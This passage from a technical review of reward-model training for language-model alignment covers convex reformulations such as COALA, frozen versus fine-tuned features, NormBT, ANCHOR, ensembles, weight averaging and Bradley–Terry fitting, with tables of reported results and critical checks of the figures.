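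4. **Constrain the vectors.** A vector belongs to a pattern only if u · φ is at least zero for every response that is on and at most zero for every response that is off. The vectors that satisfy these inequalities form a cone, which is a convex set.

The new problem minimises the preference loss plus λ times the sum of the vectors' lengths, with the vectors restricted to these cones. The patterns are fixed lists of ones and zeros, so every margin is linear in the vectors, and the Bradley–Terry loss is therefore convex in them. The penalty, which statisticians call a group penalty, is also convex. It sets whole vectors to zero because it adds their lengths instead of their squared lengths.

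To recover the network, the developer turns each nonzero vector into one hidden unit, so the network must be wide enough to hold them all. A width about equal to the number of training examples is always enough, and many solutions need far fewer units.

In the earlier example, with responses of lengths 0, 1 and 2, people chose the middle response 3 times out of 4 against each of the others, and a network with two hidden units could get stuck at a loss of 0.693. If we treat the bias as the weight on a constant feature, each hidden unit has six possible patterns: it can be on for none of the responses, all of them, only the short one, only the long one, the short and middle ones, or the middle and long ones.

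With λ = 0.01 and the mean loss, the best solution uses two negative vectors, one for the short response alone and one for the long response alone. It predicts 72% for each comparison, with a loss of 0.564 before the penalty. No small change could switch off the stuck network's units. In the convex problem, the vectors for the other patterns are present from the start, and lengthening them slightly from zero lowers the loss.

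The difficulty is the number of patterns, which grows like r(n/r)ʳ for n responses whose features have rank r. A thousand responses with ten features in general position have about 5 × 10²¹ patterns. For the 16,000 responses in 8,000 pairs, with 2,048 features, the number of patterns could have more than 2,600 digits.

For a fixed number of features, the count grows only polynomially with n. This doesn't contradict Froese and Hertrich's hardness proof, which assumes a limit on the number of hidden units, whereas the convex problem may use as many as its solution needs.

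In practice, developers sample patterns by drawing random vectors and recording which responses activate each one. Even 100 patterns over 4,096 features require 819,200 numbers. Feng and Pilanci cite proofs that the sampled problem has the same optimum as the full one under mild conditions, and nearly the same otherwise. But the solver's certificate covers only the sampled patterns. Checking whether a missing pattern would lower the loss would again require the hard search for the most useful new hidden unit.

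### COALA

Feng and Pilanci use this reformulation in a method called COALA. It freezes the language model and trains a small network on the model's last-layer hidden states in two phases.

The first phase trains the network to classify responses as preferred or rejected by solving the convex problem with sampled patterns and a squared loss. The solver splits the problem into simpler pieces and alternates between them, and its error after K iterations shrinks like 1/K.

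The second phase freezes the hidden layer and refits only the output weights θ, with the loss

log(1 + exp(−βyθ · h + γ))

Here h holds the hidden layer's outputs, y is +1 or −1 depending on the label, and β and γ are fixed positive numbers. This is logistic regression with an offset, so it is convex in θ. The formula resembles DPO's, but its probabilities come from the small network rather than the language model.

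Each phase finds the global minimum of a limited problem. The first minimises the penalised squared loss over the sampled patterns. The second minimises the logistic loss over the output weights, with the hidden layer from the first phase held fixed. That hidden layer may not be the best one for the logistic loss, because it was fitted to the squared loss. The language model's features are not optimised for the preference data either.

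For the second phase, the theorem guarantees an error that shrinks like 1/k² after k steps of accelerated gradient descent, but the published algorithm uses AdamW. If AdamW's weight decay is on, the stopping point depends on the scaling factors described above.

Feng and Pilanci compared COALA with DPO, with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations (SFT), and with ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The automatic scores come from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers against those of a reference model. The length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

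| Measure | COALA | DPO | ORPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate, EduFeedback (%) | 40.90 | 40.68 | 23.87 | 10.92 |
| Length-controlled win rate, IMDb (%) | 27.64 | 21.79 | 12.10 | 8.16 |
| Length-controlled win rate, UltraFeedback (%) | 20.64 | 18.89 | 12.91 | 7.41 |
| Share of people's choices, EduFeedback (%) | 39.1 | 28.8 | 15.5 | 16.6 |
| Share of people's choices, IMDb (%) | 42.7 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 12.4 |
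| Training computation, EduFeedback (TFLOPs) | 1,805 | 10,253 | 12,353 | 2,851 |

COALA and DPO are effectively tied on EduFeedback, with DPO slightly ahead without the length correction (38.53% against 38.20%). COALA has a clearer lead on the other two datasets.

EduFeedback also suits a frozen model unusually well. It contains tutoring conversations generated by GPT-4o. The chosen response is the tutor's immediate answer to a student's question, and the rejected one is the tutor's next reply, which usually answers a later question. A head can separate many of these pairs by checking whether the response addresses the prompt, which a language model's features probably encode. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored competing answers to the same prompt, the first-phase classifier was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 71.0% on EduFeedback.

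COALA's training computation is 17.6% of DPO's in the table, but these figures exclude the supervised fine-tuning of the model both methods started from. That fine-tuning had already adapted COALA's frozen features to each dataset's text. If we add its 2,851 TFLOPs to both totals, COALA's computation rises to about 36% of DPO's.

The absolute figures also seem too low. A forward pass through a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 billion operations per token, so 1,805 trillion operations would cover only about two tokens for each training pair. The figures must leave out part of the work or use a different unit.

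In the human study, 107 volunteers (50 from a deep learning class and 57 from the technology industry) answered 25 multiple-choice questions per dataset without knowing which method had produced each option. They picked the most helpful answer for EduFeedback and the most positive film review for IMDb.

Feng and Pilanci give 95% intervals based on a sample of 107. On EduFeedback, COALA's interval (29.9% to 48.3%) overlaps DPO's (20.2% to 37.4%). If we treat the study as 107 independent choices, COALA's lead of 10.3 points has a standard error of about 7.9. On IMDb the lead is 17.9 points, with a standard error of about 7.8, which is much stronger evidence. These calculations ignore the small number of questions, and the results varied a lot from question to question. On one IMDb question, 57.0% chose ORPO's answer and 34.6% chose COALA's.

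### How the trained head changes the text

COALA never changes the language model's parameters, so the head has to act while the model is generating. Feng and Pilanci describe the procedure in an appendix:

1. The frozen language model proposes likely next tokens.
2. COALA appends each candidate to the text so far, computes the last-layer hidden state and scores it with the head.
3. It rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
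4. It uses the rescaled scores to raise or lower the candidates' probabilities, then samples one token.

The head intervenes only at every fifth token, and the language model generates the tokens in between as usual. The head can therefore promote a continuation that is already likely under the model, but it can't introduce one that the model would never generate.

The rescaling discards much of what the logistic fit has learned. Scores of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do scores of −5, 0 and 5. The head therefore has the same influence whether its scores for the candidates are far apart or nearly equal. Multiplying all the output weights by a positive number would not change the rescaled scores, so only the direction of the weights matters. The head also has to score unfinished responses, although it was trained only on complete ones.

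Guided generation takes extra computation every time someone uses the model, which the training figures don't include. If COALA scores five candidates at every fifth token, as its listed settings suggest, it takes nearly twice as many forward steps as unguided generation.

Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that freezing limits what the method can learn. They expect it to fall behind full fine-tuning when the features don't encode what separates the responses, as with subtle differences in creative writing. They also expect problems when a task requires a structural change in how the model writes. They recommend the method for short, factual conversations and for settings with little computing power.

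### Frozen and tuned features compared

Comparing COALA with DPO can't show how much freezing the features hurts performance, because the two methods differ in too many other ways. Better evidence comes from reward models trained on the same choices with and without frozen features.

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) include such a comparison in *GRAM* as a baseline for their own method. They trained Llama reward models on 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection and tested the models on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two outside benchmarks. Li and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset with AI-generated labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

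| Study and model | Test data | Tuned | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 8B | Unified-Feedback (same source) | 69.3 | 66.6 |
| | RewardBench | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| | HHH-Alignment | 76.0 | 77.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, 3B | Unified-Feedback (same source) | 68.3 | 63.0 |
| | RewardBench | 72.8 | 70.5 |
| | HHH-Alignment | 76.1 | 67.5 |
| Li and colleagues, 2B | RLAIF-V (same source) | 63.7 | 55.1 |
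| | Multimodal RewardBench | 68.6 | 57.7 |
| | VL-RewardBench, without overlapping items | 72.7 | 67.2 |

Tuning the features worked better than freezing them in every comparison on data from the same source as the training pairs. On outside data, freezing helped only the 8B model, and the gains of 0.8 and 1.5 points are small enough to be due to chance. These results give little support to the popular argument that frozen features generalise better because training can't distort them.

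Wang and colleagues say that freezing can improve generalisation, but not consistently. The 2.6-point improvement they quote comes from a different kind of reward model, which outputs its verdict as text. In that model they froze only the token embeddings. For the models in the table, they fixed the base model's features and trained "the nonlinear components". If those components include a hidden layer, their frozen fits aren't convex either.

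The comparison by Li and colleagues uses a truly linear head, and it shows the largest losses from freezing on data from the training source. The comparison is imperfect because the frozen and tuned runs followed different training schedules and each result comes from a single run.

Changing the training pairs closed much of the gap. Li and colleagues trained a head on frozen features using 15,000 edited captions. It scored 74.7% on the same VL-RewardBench items, slightly above the 72.7% of the model tuned on RLAIF-V. Each edited caption differs from the original in a colour, number, size or position, and such differences seem easy to detect from the frozen features. The head was right on 82% of held-out caption pairs, compared with 55% for the RLAIF-V head.

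The sparsity study is inconclusive on this point. Yao and colleagues report 66.8% for a fully tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one dataset, and 67.7% with an L1 penalty on its last layer. They fitted the frozen heads to small samples, so the two experiments mainly test different things. The penalty also constrains the model less when the features are trainable, because the network can enlarge a feature and shrink its weight without changing the reward.

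### When freezing is enough

Freezing the features is enough when they contain what people's choices depend on, in a form the head can use. The developer can test this by fitting a linear head to many more choices than there are features. If the head still orders barely more than half of the training pairs correctly once the gradient has vanished, the remaining explanations are noisy choices and inadequate features.

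To tell these apart, the developer can ask several people about the same pairs. If they often disagree, no reward model can predict their choices well. If they agree and the head still fails, the developer can try other layers, then a kernel or a convex network on the best layer. These fits stay convex and need no further training of the language model. If these fits also fail, the frozen features probably lack the necessary information, and tuning them is worth giving up the guarantee.

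Freezing the features is useful when the dataset is small, because a large network can't reliably learn new features from a few hundred choices. It is also useful when the reward model needs frequent updates. When a reward model is used to train a language model, the language model's responses gradually move away from those in the preference data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by updating the reward model at every training step. To keep the computation manageable, it freezes the reward model's underlying language model and trains only the scoring head and an attention component, which takes the current hidden states of the language model being trained as input.

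The attention component makes their problem non-convex. Their labels also come from the reward model, with its highest-scoring response labeled the winner and its lowest-scoring one the loser. A developer who can collect fresh human choices could instead refit a linear head after each round. With a few thousand features, the refit is fast, and if the loss includes a ridge penalty, it reaches the same minimum regardless of the previous round's weights.

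## Training features and weights together in practice

When frozen features don't contain what people's choices depend on, the developer has to train the network along with the head. The starting point, the step size and when training stops then help determine which reward model results, whereas in a convex fit with a single minimum, the starting point and step size affect only how long the solver takes.

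### The usual recipe

The developer uses the Bradley–Terry loss to train the pretrained network and a new linear head together. According to Lambert, most developers pass over the data only once to avoid overfitting. Training can be very short. One pass over 80,000 pairs takes about 310 steps at 256 pairs per step.

When features are learned along with the weights, the loss is no longer convex, so training isn't guaranteed to reach a global minimum. Practitioners instead start from useful features and use a small learning rate and a single pass over the data to keep the parameters near that start. They then use held-out choices to select among runs. For a final model, Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates over a wide range, searching more finely around the best, and running several random seeds with the best few settings.

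Lambert also warns that the winner of such a search may have won by chance. With 1,000 held-out pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the best of ten equally good runs can easily score a point higher than the others. The developer needs a second held-out set to measure the winner's accuracy.

### Fitting the head before the network

A new head usually starts with random or zero weights, and training the features with it from that start can damage good features. Suppose a pretrained network has one feature, correctness, which it computes as v₁x₁ + v₂x₂. x₁ is 1 for a correct answer about code, x₂ is 1 for a correct answer about history, and pretraining has set v₁ = v₂ = 1. The head multiplies the feature by u. All the training pairs are about code, and people choose the correct answer in 3 of 4 comparisons.

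With frozen features, the best head is u = log 3, which predicts 75% for code and, correctly let us say, 75% for history. Joint training changes u and v₁ but never v₂, because no pair involves history. With very small steps, u² − v₁² stays constant, so we can calculate where training ends:

| Starting head u | Final u | Final v₁ | Prediction for code | Prediction for history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
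| 0 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 75% | 70% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 0.60 | 75% | 86% |
| log 3 (fitted first) | 1.10 | 1.00 | 75% | 75% |

All three runs reach the lowest possible training loss, 0.562. In the first two, the code part of the feature changed to make up for a badly chosen head, while the history part did not change.

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fits the head on frozen features before training the whole network. The first stage is convex, so joint training can start from the lowest loss that the original features allow. This recovers a little of the guarantee lost when features are learned, because as long as joint training does not raise the loss, the final model fits the training choices at least as well as the best frozen model.

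If the frozen features separate the data, the first stage needs a ridge penalty or early stopping. Otherwise the head can grow until the residuals almost vanish, which leaves almost no gradient for training the network. Even though the head was fitted first, the features, once unfrozen, start to change as soon as changing them lowers the loss.

### Small updates for similar responses

With a linear head, the gradient for one pair has two parts. Let h be the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses, p the predicted probability of the observed choice, and w the head's weights. The head's part is −(1 − p)h. The network's part is −(1 − p)Jᵀw, where J holds the derivatives of h with respect to the network's parameters. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, assume that J is at most a constant G times as large as h. The whole gradient then has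 length at most

(1 − p) |h| √(1 + G²|w|²)

The first factor is the prediction error, which ought to drive learning. The second is the distance between the two responses' features, so two responses that the network represents almost identically produce a small update even when the model ranks them wrongly.

Such pairs can be very important. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, two Go programs for finding a number's largest prime factor differ by a single letter. The correct program checks whether the candidate factor is prime, while the other checks the original number. In RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models, the reasoning pairs have the smallest average distance and the smallest gradients.

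The formula is an upper bound and depends on the assumption about J, but the measurements support it. Among pairs with similar prediction errors, the gradient grew with distance. The correlation between |h| and the full length of the margin's gradient was 0.93 for a Gemma model, and for a Llama model it rose from 0.68 at the start of training to 0.93 later.

With frozen features, the same scaling does no lasting harm if the solver runs until the total gradient reaches zero, because every pair then has the influence it should have on the final weights. Training for a single pass over the data stops long before the gradient reaches zero.

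Xie and colleagues' correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by μ/|h|, where |h| is the pair's distance and μ is a running average of these distances. For two pairs with margin zero, at distances 10 and 1, the head gradients have lengths 5 and 0.5. With μ = 5.5, NormBT makes both 2.75. The distant pair's margin still grows faster, because the same change in the weights moves it ten times as far.

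These are the accuracies on RewardBench, in per cent:

| Base model, training data | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

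The gains are concentrated in the categories where the analysis predicts them, while accuracy fell in some others. For example, Llama's score on ordinary chat fell from 86.0% to 83.8% with the Skywork data. In a separate test with five seeds per method and half as much data, reasoning improved by 5.2 ± 2.1 points and the average by 1.5 ± 0.6. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

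Without the running average, accuracy fell to 67.8%, well below that of the standard loss. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the distances changing considerably while the network trains. Dividing by the raw distance also changes the overall step size, so part of the drop may come from a poorly matched learning rate.

With frozen features and a fixed μ, NormBT would only multiply each pair's loss by a constant, so the total loss would stay convex. If the reward model can represent people's true preferences, the best fit would still approach them as the amount of data grows. In joint training, the multipliers change with the features, and the method doesn't differentiate through them, so the updates need not follow the gradient of any single loss. NormBT may also amplify noise when two responses have similar features because they are near-duplicates and the choice between them was arbitrary.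 Xie and colleagues removed pairs with equal ratings, which reduces that risk in their data.

### Features that drift towards one dataset

Something similar to the code-and-history example happens in real reward models. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models on one set of preferences and tested them on other sets of the same broad kind. They were studying weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. This setup stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

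In one setting, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters learned from the correct labels for half of HelpSteer3, a dataset about helpfulness. It then labelled the other half to train a model with 8 billion parameters. On new HelpSteer3 pairs, the larger model was 75.7% accurate, compared with 74.0% for the smaller one. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the larger model's accuracy was 54.4%, barely better than guessing.

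Le and colleagues' remedy, ANCHOR, penalises movement of the features. It keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained network and adds to the loss

λ × the mean squared difference between the two networks' final hidden states

averaged over the tokens of each response and over the entries of each state. As λ grows, the features of the training responses become effectively frozen, so the penalty covers the range between joint training and the convex fit. In the code-and-history example, a penalty on (v₁ − 1)² of any positive strength makes the third row of the table the only best fit, because only there are both the loss and the penalty at their lowest.

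The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent after training on HelpSteer3.

| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's labels, no remedy | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Early stopping | 76.5 | 56.8 | 70.2 |
| Penalty on parameter movement | 76.7 | 57.1 | 72.9 |
| ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Correct labels, no remedy | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

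Across all datasets and both model families, ANCHOR was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons. It added about 14% to the training time in one measured run. In some cases it lowered accuracy, for example from 59.4% to 56.8% on the Anthropic data for a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3.

The evidence that drift causes the poor transfer is only suggestive. ANCHOR kept the features closer to the original ones, but the best setting was the weakest of the three penalties that Le and colleagues tried, not the one that moved the features least. An even weaker penalty might do better.

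In a more direct test, Le and colleagues froze the trained models' features, which makes the fit convex, and fitted new linear heads using correct HelpSteer3 labels. On the Anthropic data, a head on ANCHOR's features scored 60.0% and one on the unpenalised features 55.1%, so the penalty had preserved information that transfers. But the datasets also differ in prompts, response styles and labelling rules, and Le and colleagues say they haven't shown that drift is the only cause.

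Most of the transfer problem comes from the change of dataset rather than from weak labels. On average, the unpenalised students fell 6.4 points short of a model trained on correct labels from the dataset being tested, while models trained on correct labels from a different dataset fell 5.2 points short. ANCHOR reduced the students' shortfall to 5.5 points, which removes most of the harm from weak labels but leaves nearly all of the harm from changing datasets.

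### Runs that agree on the test data and disagree elsewhere

The three runs in the code-and-history example would look identical on any test set about code. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found the same pattern in language models. They pretrained T5, an early Google language model, five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three model sizes.

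The models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. The largest ones, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on a task about summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Eisenstein and colleagues then had each model pick the best of 16 newly generated summaries. Two models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary 57% of the time, and two from different runs only 40%. Two models picking at random would agree 6% of the time. Disagreement grew when they trained a language model to earn high rewards, because its outputs moved away from the preference data.

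Fine-tuning seeds can matter more than pretraining seeds. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) summarises earlier work on the language model BERT in which changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement than changing the fine-tuning seed. That work compared predictions on ordinary tasks, while Eisenstein and colleagues looked at outputs selected for high reward, so both results may hold.

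Raw rewards exaggerate disagreement between reward models, because a constant that depends only on the prompt changes the rewards but cancels out of every margin. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports both rewards and margins for ten models trained on the same data. The variance of a response's reward across the models ranged from 3 to 14, and the margins between chosen and rejected responses also varied substantially, so the models differed by more than such constants.

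One response is to average the rewards of several models, together called an ensemble. The logistic loss is convex in the margin, even though it is not convex in the networks' weights, so for each pair the loss at the average margin is at most the average of the members' losses. The ensemble's loss on any dataset is therefore no higher than its members' average loss, though it can be higher than the best member's loss.

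In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared each pick with an ordinary output. Picks by single models won 85.3% of the time. Picks by ensembles of five models won 87.3% of the time when the models had different fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% when they had different pretraining seeds. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it could make the same mistakes as the smaller ones, but a separate language model used as a judge also preferred the ensembles' picks.

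Ensembles can't correct an error that all their members make. After a language model was trained against an ensemble for helpfulness, about half of its answers were lists, compared with 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every member had learned to reward lists and longer summaries, so the members didn't disagree in a way that would have revealed the error.

### Averaging the parameters

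Running an ensemble of six reward models takes six times the computation of running one. Ramé and colleagues instead average the models' parameters, so only one network has to be run. Averaging may fail when the loss is non-convex, because the midpoint between two good solutions can be useless, as when two networks have the same hidden units in a different order.

Interpolating between the weights of separately trained reward models worked because all the models started from the same pretrained network. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned small versions of Google's PaLM on summaries, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and the checkpoint at which reward training began. They then moved in a straight line from one model's weights to another's and measured accuracy on 92,000 comparisons of a kind the models had not been trained on. At every point, accuracy was at least as high as the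 corresponding weighted average of the two original models' accuracies. The differences were small, with all accuracies between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

The benefit was larger when the averaged model was used to train a language model. Its outputs beat those of a language model trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. The same AI labeller that produced the preference data judged the outputs, so the figure doesn't measure what people would prefer.

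*Merge and Guide* (2025) later extended the idea to models that predict reward during text generation, and found that averaging their parameters gave nearly the same results as averaging their predictions. *UMM-RM* (2025) averages specialised parts within one reward model, and notes that this may reduce variance only if the parts are compatible and their errors are diverse. Lambert describes merging as an established tool that lacks established best practices.

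Averaging parameters requires reward models that start from the same pretrained weights, but Eisenstein and colleagues found in the seed experiments that such models make the most similar errors.

### What averaging suggests about the loss surface

Two trained networks are linearly connected if the loss rises little along the straight line between their parameters. *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions* (2026) attributes this definition to Frankle and colleagues. If the reward is nearly linear in the parameters along that line, the model halfway between two solutions gives nearly the average of their rewards, as an ensemble of the two would. Because the loss is convex in the margin, the halfway model's loss is then at most the average of the two solutions' losses, plus the approximation error.

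*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) supports this account for image classifiers. Once a network's gradients stop changing during training, the weight-averaged network and the ensemble make nearly the same predictions. The success of weight averaging therefore suggests that fine-tuning runs from the same starting point often stay in a region where the loss is roughly convex along the lines between their solutions.

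The loss need not be convex there. In the code-and-history example, averaging the first two runs gives u = 1.34 and v₁ = 0.95. The training loss at this average is 0.565, slightly above the 0.562 of both runs, so the loss is not convex between them. Yet the average predicts 79% for history, closer to the right answer than either run. Without a shared starting point, two runs could end at exactly opposite parameters, whose average is the saddle point described earlier.

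If the reward were linear in the parameters, averaging two models' parameters would give the same rewards as an ensemble, which averages the models' rewards. Ramé and colleagues found that the two methods differ. When they swapped a quarter of the training labels, the parameter-averaged model memorised fewer of the false labels than the ensemble and did better on new data. In their simplified theory, each run learns a feature with some probability q. An ensemble gives the feature a weight proportional to q, but averaging parameters gives q², because the average head multiplies the average feature map. A feature learned in 90% of runs therefore outweighs one learned in 30% by nine to one with parameter averaging, compared with three to one in an ensemble.

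Their test also measures accuracy, which can fall even when the loss improves. Suppose two linear reward models have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two pairs have feature differences (1, −3) and (−3, 1). Each model orders one pair correctly. The average of their weights orders neither pair correctly, even though the loss is convex and is lower for the average than for either model.

The opposite can happen in wide networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) explains their connectivity by a property that makes the output of the network halfway between two L-layer networks equal to the ensemble's output (the average of the two) multiplied by 2^(1 − L). With four layers, every margin is an eighth of the ensemble's. The ranking is the same, so accuracy doesn't suffer, but the loss on a pair with margin 4 rises from 0.018 to 0.474.

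If the loss along a line never exceeds the average of the losses at its two ends, that still proves little, because the loss could dip several times in between, and an experiment checks only a few lines. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports that a curved path sometimes joins two solutions better than a straight one, so their midpoint may not be the best combination.

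Performance can fall sharply along the straight line between two sets of weights. Le and colleagues scaled the unpenalised student's update back towards the pretrained start. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 was almost unchanged at three quarters of the update (75.4%) but dropped to 56.8% at half. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), mixing a reward model with the network it came from never beat the better of the two, and the mixtures scored lower on visual understanding than linear interpolation between the two networks' scores would predict. Both experiments mixed a solution with its starting point, whereas Ramé and colleagues mixed two solutions. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which averages language models trained on different rewards, sensibly treats linear connectivity as a working hypothesis that depends on a good pretrained start.

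### A checklist for joint training

A developer can't certify a jointly trained reward model, but four checks can catch most of the failures described here.

1. Compare it with a linear head on the original features. Joint training could always leave the network unchanged, so a training loss above the frozen minimum, measured with the same loss and penalty, proves that training hasn't reached the lowest loss. If the frozen features separate the data and there is no penalty, only the comparison on held-out pairs is informative. A joint model that wins on held-out pairs from the training source but loses on other datasets has probably drifted.

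2. Train with several seeds, including different random heads if the recipe uses them. If the final training losses differ clearly, at least the worse runs have missed the minimum. Equal losses are reassuring about the procedure's stability but, as with Bianconi's ten fits, don't rule out a lower minimum.

3. Measure disagreement on new data. The most useful data are responses from the language model that the reward model will score, and they need no labels. The developer counts how often two runs order a pair differently or pick different winners from a set of 16. Frequent disagreement means that the preference data don't settle these cases, so they are good candidates for new comparisons. Agreement doesn't show that the runs are right, as the lists and long summaries demonstrate.

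4. Plot the training loss along the line between two solutions, at ten or so evenly spaced points. A point above the straight line joining the two end losses proves that the loss isn't convex. If a single positive multiplier on all the margins removes the hump, the rewards have only shrunk and the ranking may be intact. A high hump that remains means that the two runs found incompatible solutions, so the developer should average their rewards and not their parameters. If there is no hump, the averaged model is worth testing on held-out pairs, though the loss may still be non-convex elsewhere.

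## What the best-fitting reward tells you about preferences

A solver that reaches the lowest loss has found the reward that best predicts the recorded choices, but that reward can still misrepresent people's preferences. It gives each response a single number, but people's choices may not fit any such scale. When raters disagree, their pooled choices can form a cycle, with A usually chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. The comparisons may also contain almost no information about the response with the highest fitted reward.

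### The closest Bradley–Terry model

With unlimited data, the mean loss is the entropy of people's choices plus the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. If people follow a Bradley–Terry model, as Zhu and colleagues assume, that divergence is zero at the true reward. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) drop that assumption and show that fitting then finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, with more weight on pairs that people compare more often.

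An example in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows how much the weighting can matter. Response A is better than B, and B is better than C. C's faults are obvious next to B, but A's merits take effort to notice, so people choose B over C 88% of the time but choose A over either B or C only 60% of the time. In each pair, the majority chooses the better response. The table compares these choices with the best fits for two ways of collecting the data.

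| Choice | People | Fit, pairs compared equally often | Fit, A–B compared twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% | 52% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% | 73% |

With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit ranks B above A. The lopsided result between B and C pulls B's reward up, and the other comparisons don't fully offset this. Doubling the number of A–B comparisons restores the right order, although nobody's preferences have changed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a related example with two groups of two responses. People's average log-odds favour one group, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the other group the higher mean reward.

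Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result on synthetic data. They altered a set of choice probabilities so that no reward could match them, while keeping the closest Bradley–Terry model the same. They then trained small neural networks on 128 to 131,072 comparisons. With more data, the root mean square error in the reward, measured against that closest model, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on the altered data and from 0.24 to 0.10 on the original data. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the original data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the altered data, because even the closest Bradley–Terry model predicts those probabilities incorrectly.

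### When one number per response is enough

Reward differences add up to zero around any loop of responses, such as from A to B to C and back to A. A reward can therefore match people's choices exactly only if the log-odds of those choices also add up to zero around every loop. In Xing's example, the log-odds add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Xing proves that the zero-sum condition is also sufficient and finds a cyclic component in Chatbot Arena votes that is larger than sampling noise can explain. Scores on such a leaderboard therefore can't reproduce the vote shares exactly, however well the solver works.

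Pukdee and colleagues give a condition on how the pairs arise. An exact fit exists if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The matching reward is

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x)/p₋(y | x))

For example, suppose a developer always labels a strong model's response as chosen and a weak model's as rejected. If the strong model answers briefly 60% of the time and the weak one 20%, a brief answer gets reward log 3 and a long one gets −log 2. These rewards imply that a brief answer beats a long one 86% of the time, which matches the data. But the reward measures how likely it is that the strong model wrote the response. It reflects people's preferences only to the extent that people prefer the strong model's habits.

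Pukdee and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when someone made the chosen response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then strongly dependent. An exact fit is still possible. If each response appears only with its own edited copy, the comparisons contain no loops, so separate scores for each response can match any choice probabilities, though a linear head has less freedom.

### Margin and connectivity

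When the true reward belongs to the family being fitted, the remaining error comes from limited data. The fitted reward orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the pair's margin is smaller than the true margin, so pairs with large true margins are easier to rank.

The error bound for linear rewards applies to the pairs that people compared. Connectivity, λ, determines how much larger the error can be on other pairs. Take two rewards in the family and divide the mean squared difference between their margins on the training pairs by the same quantity on the test pairs. λ is the smallest possible value of this ratio. The mean squared error on the test pairs is therefore at most 1/λ times that on the training pairs.

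For a linear reward, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of

Σ_test^(−1/2) Σ_train Σ_test^(−1/2)

where each Σ is the mean outer product of the feature differences. Suppose the features are answering the question and length, uncorrelated across pairs. Answering varies equally in both sets, but responses typically differ by 10 words in the training pairs and by 100 in the test pairs. Connectivity is then 0.01. An error of 0.5 in the length weight (per hundred words) changes a typical training margin by 0.05 and a typical test margin by 0.5.

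Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in one bound. For any threshold k, accuracy is at least the share of test pairs with a true margin of k or more, minus a term proportional to 1/(k²λ). That term also shrinks with more data and grows with the complexity of the family.

In the synthetic experiments, connectivity fell when the rejected responses had mostly high or mostly low true rewards. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Multiplying the target reward by a larger constant increased the margins but reduced connectivity, so a developer can't always have both. Choosing the rejected responses to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

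They also trained linear heads on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested every head on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which another reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Fitted margin | Connectivity × 10,000 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
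| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

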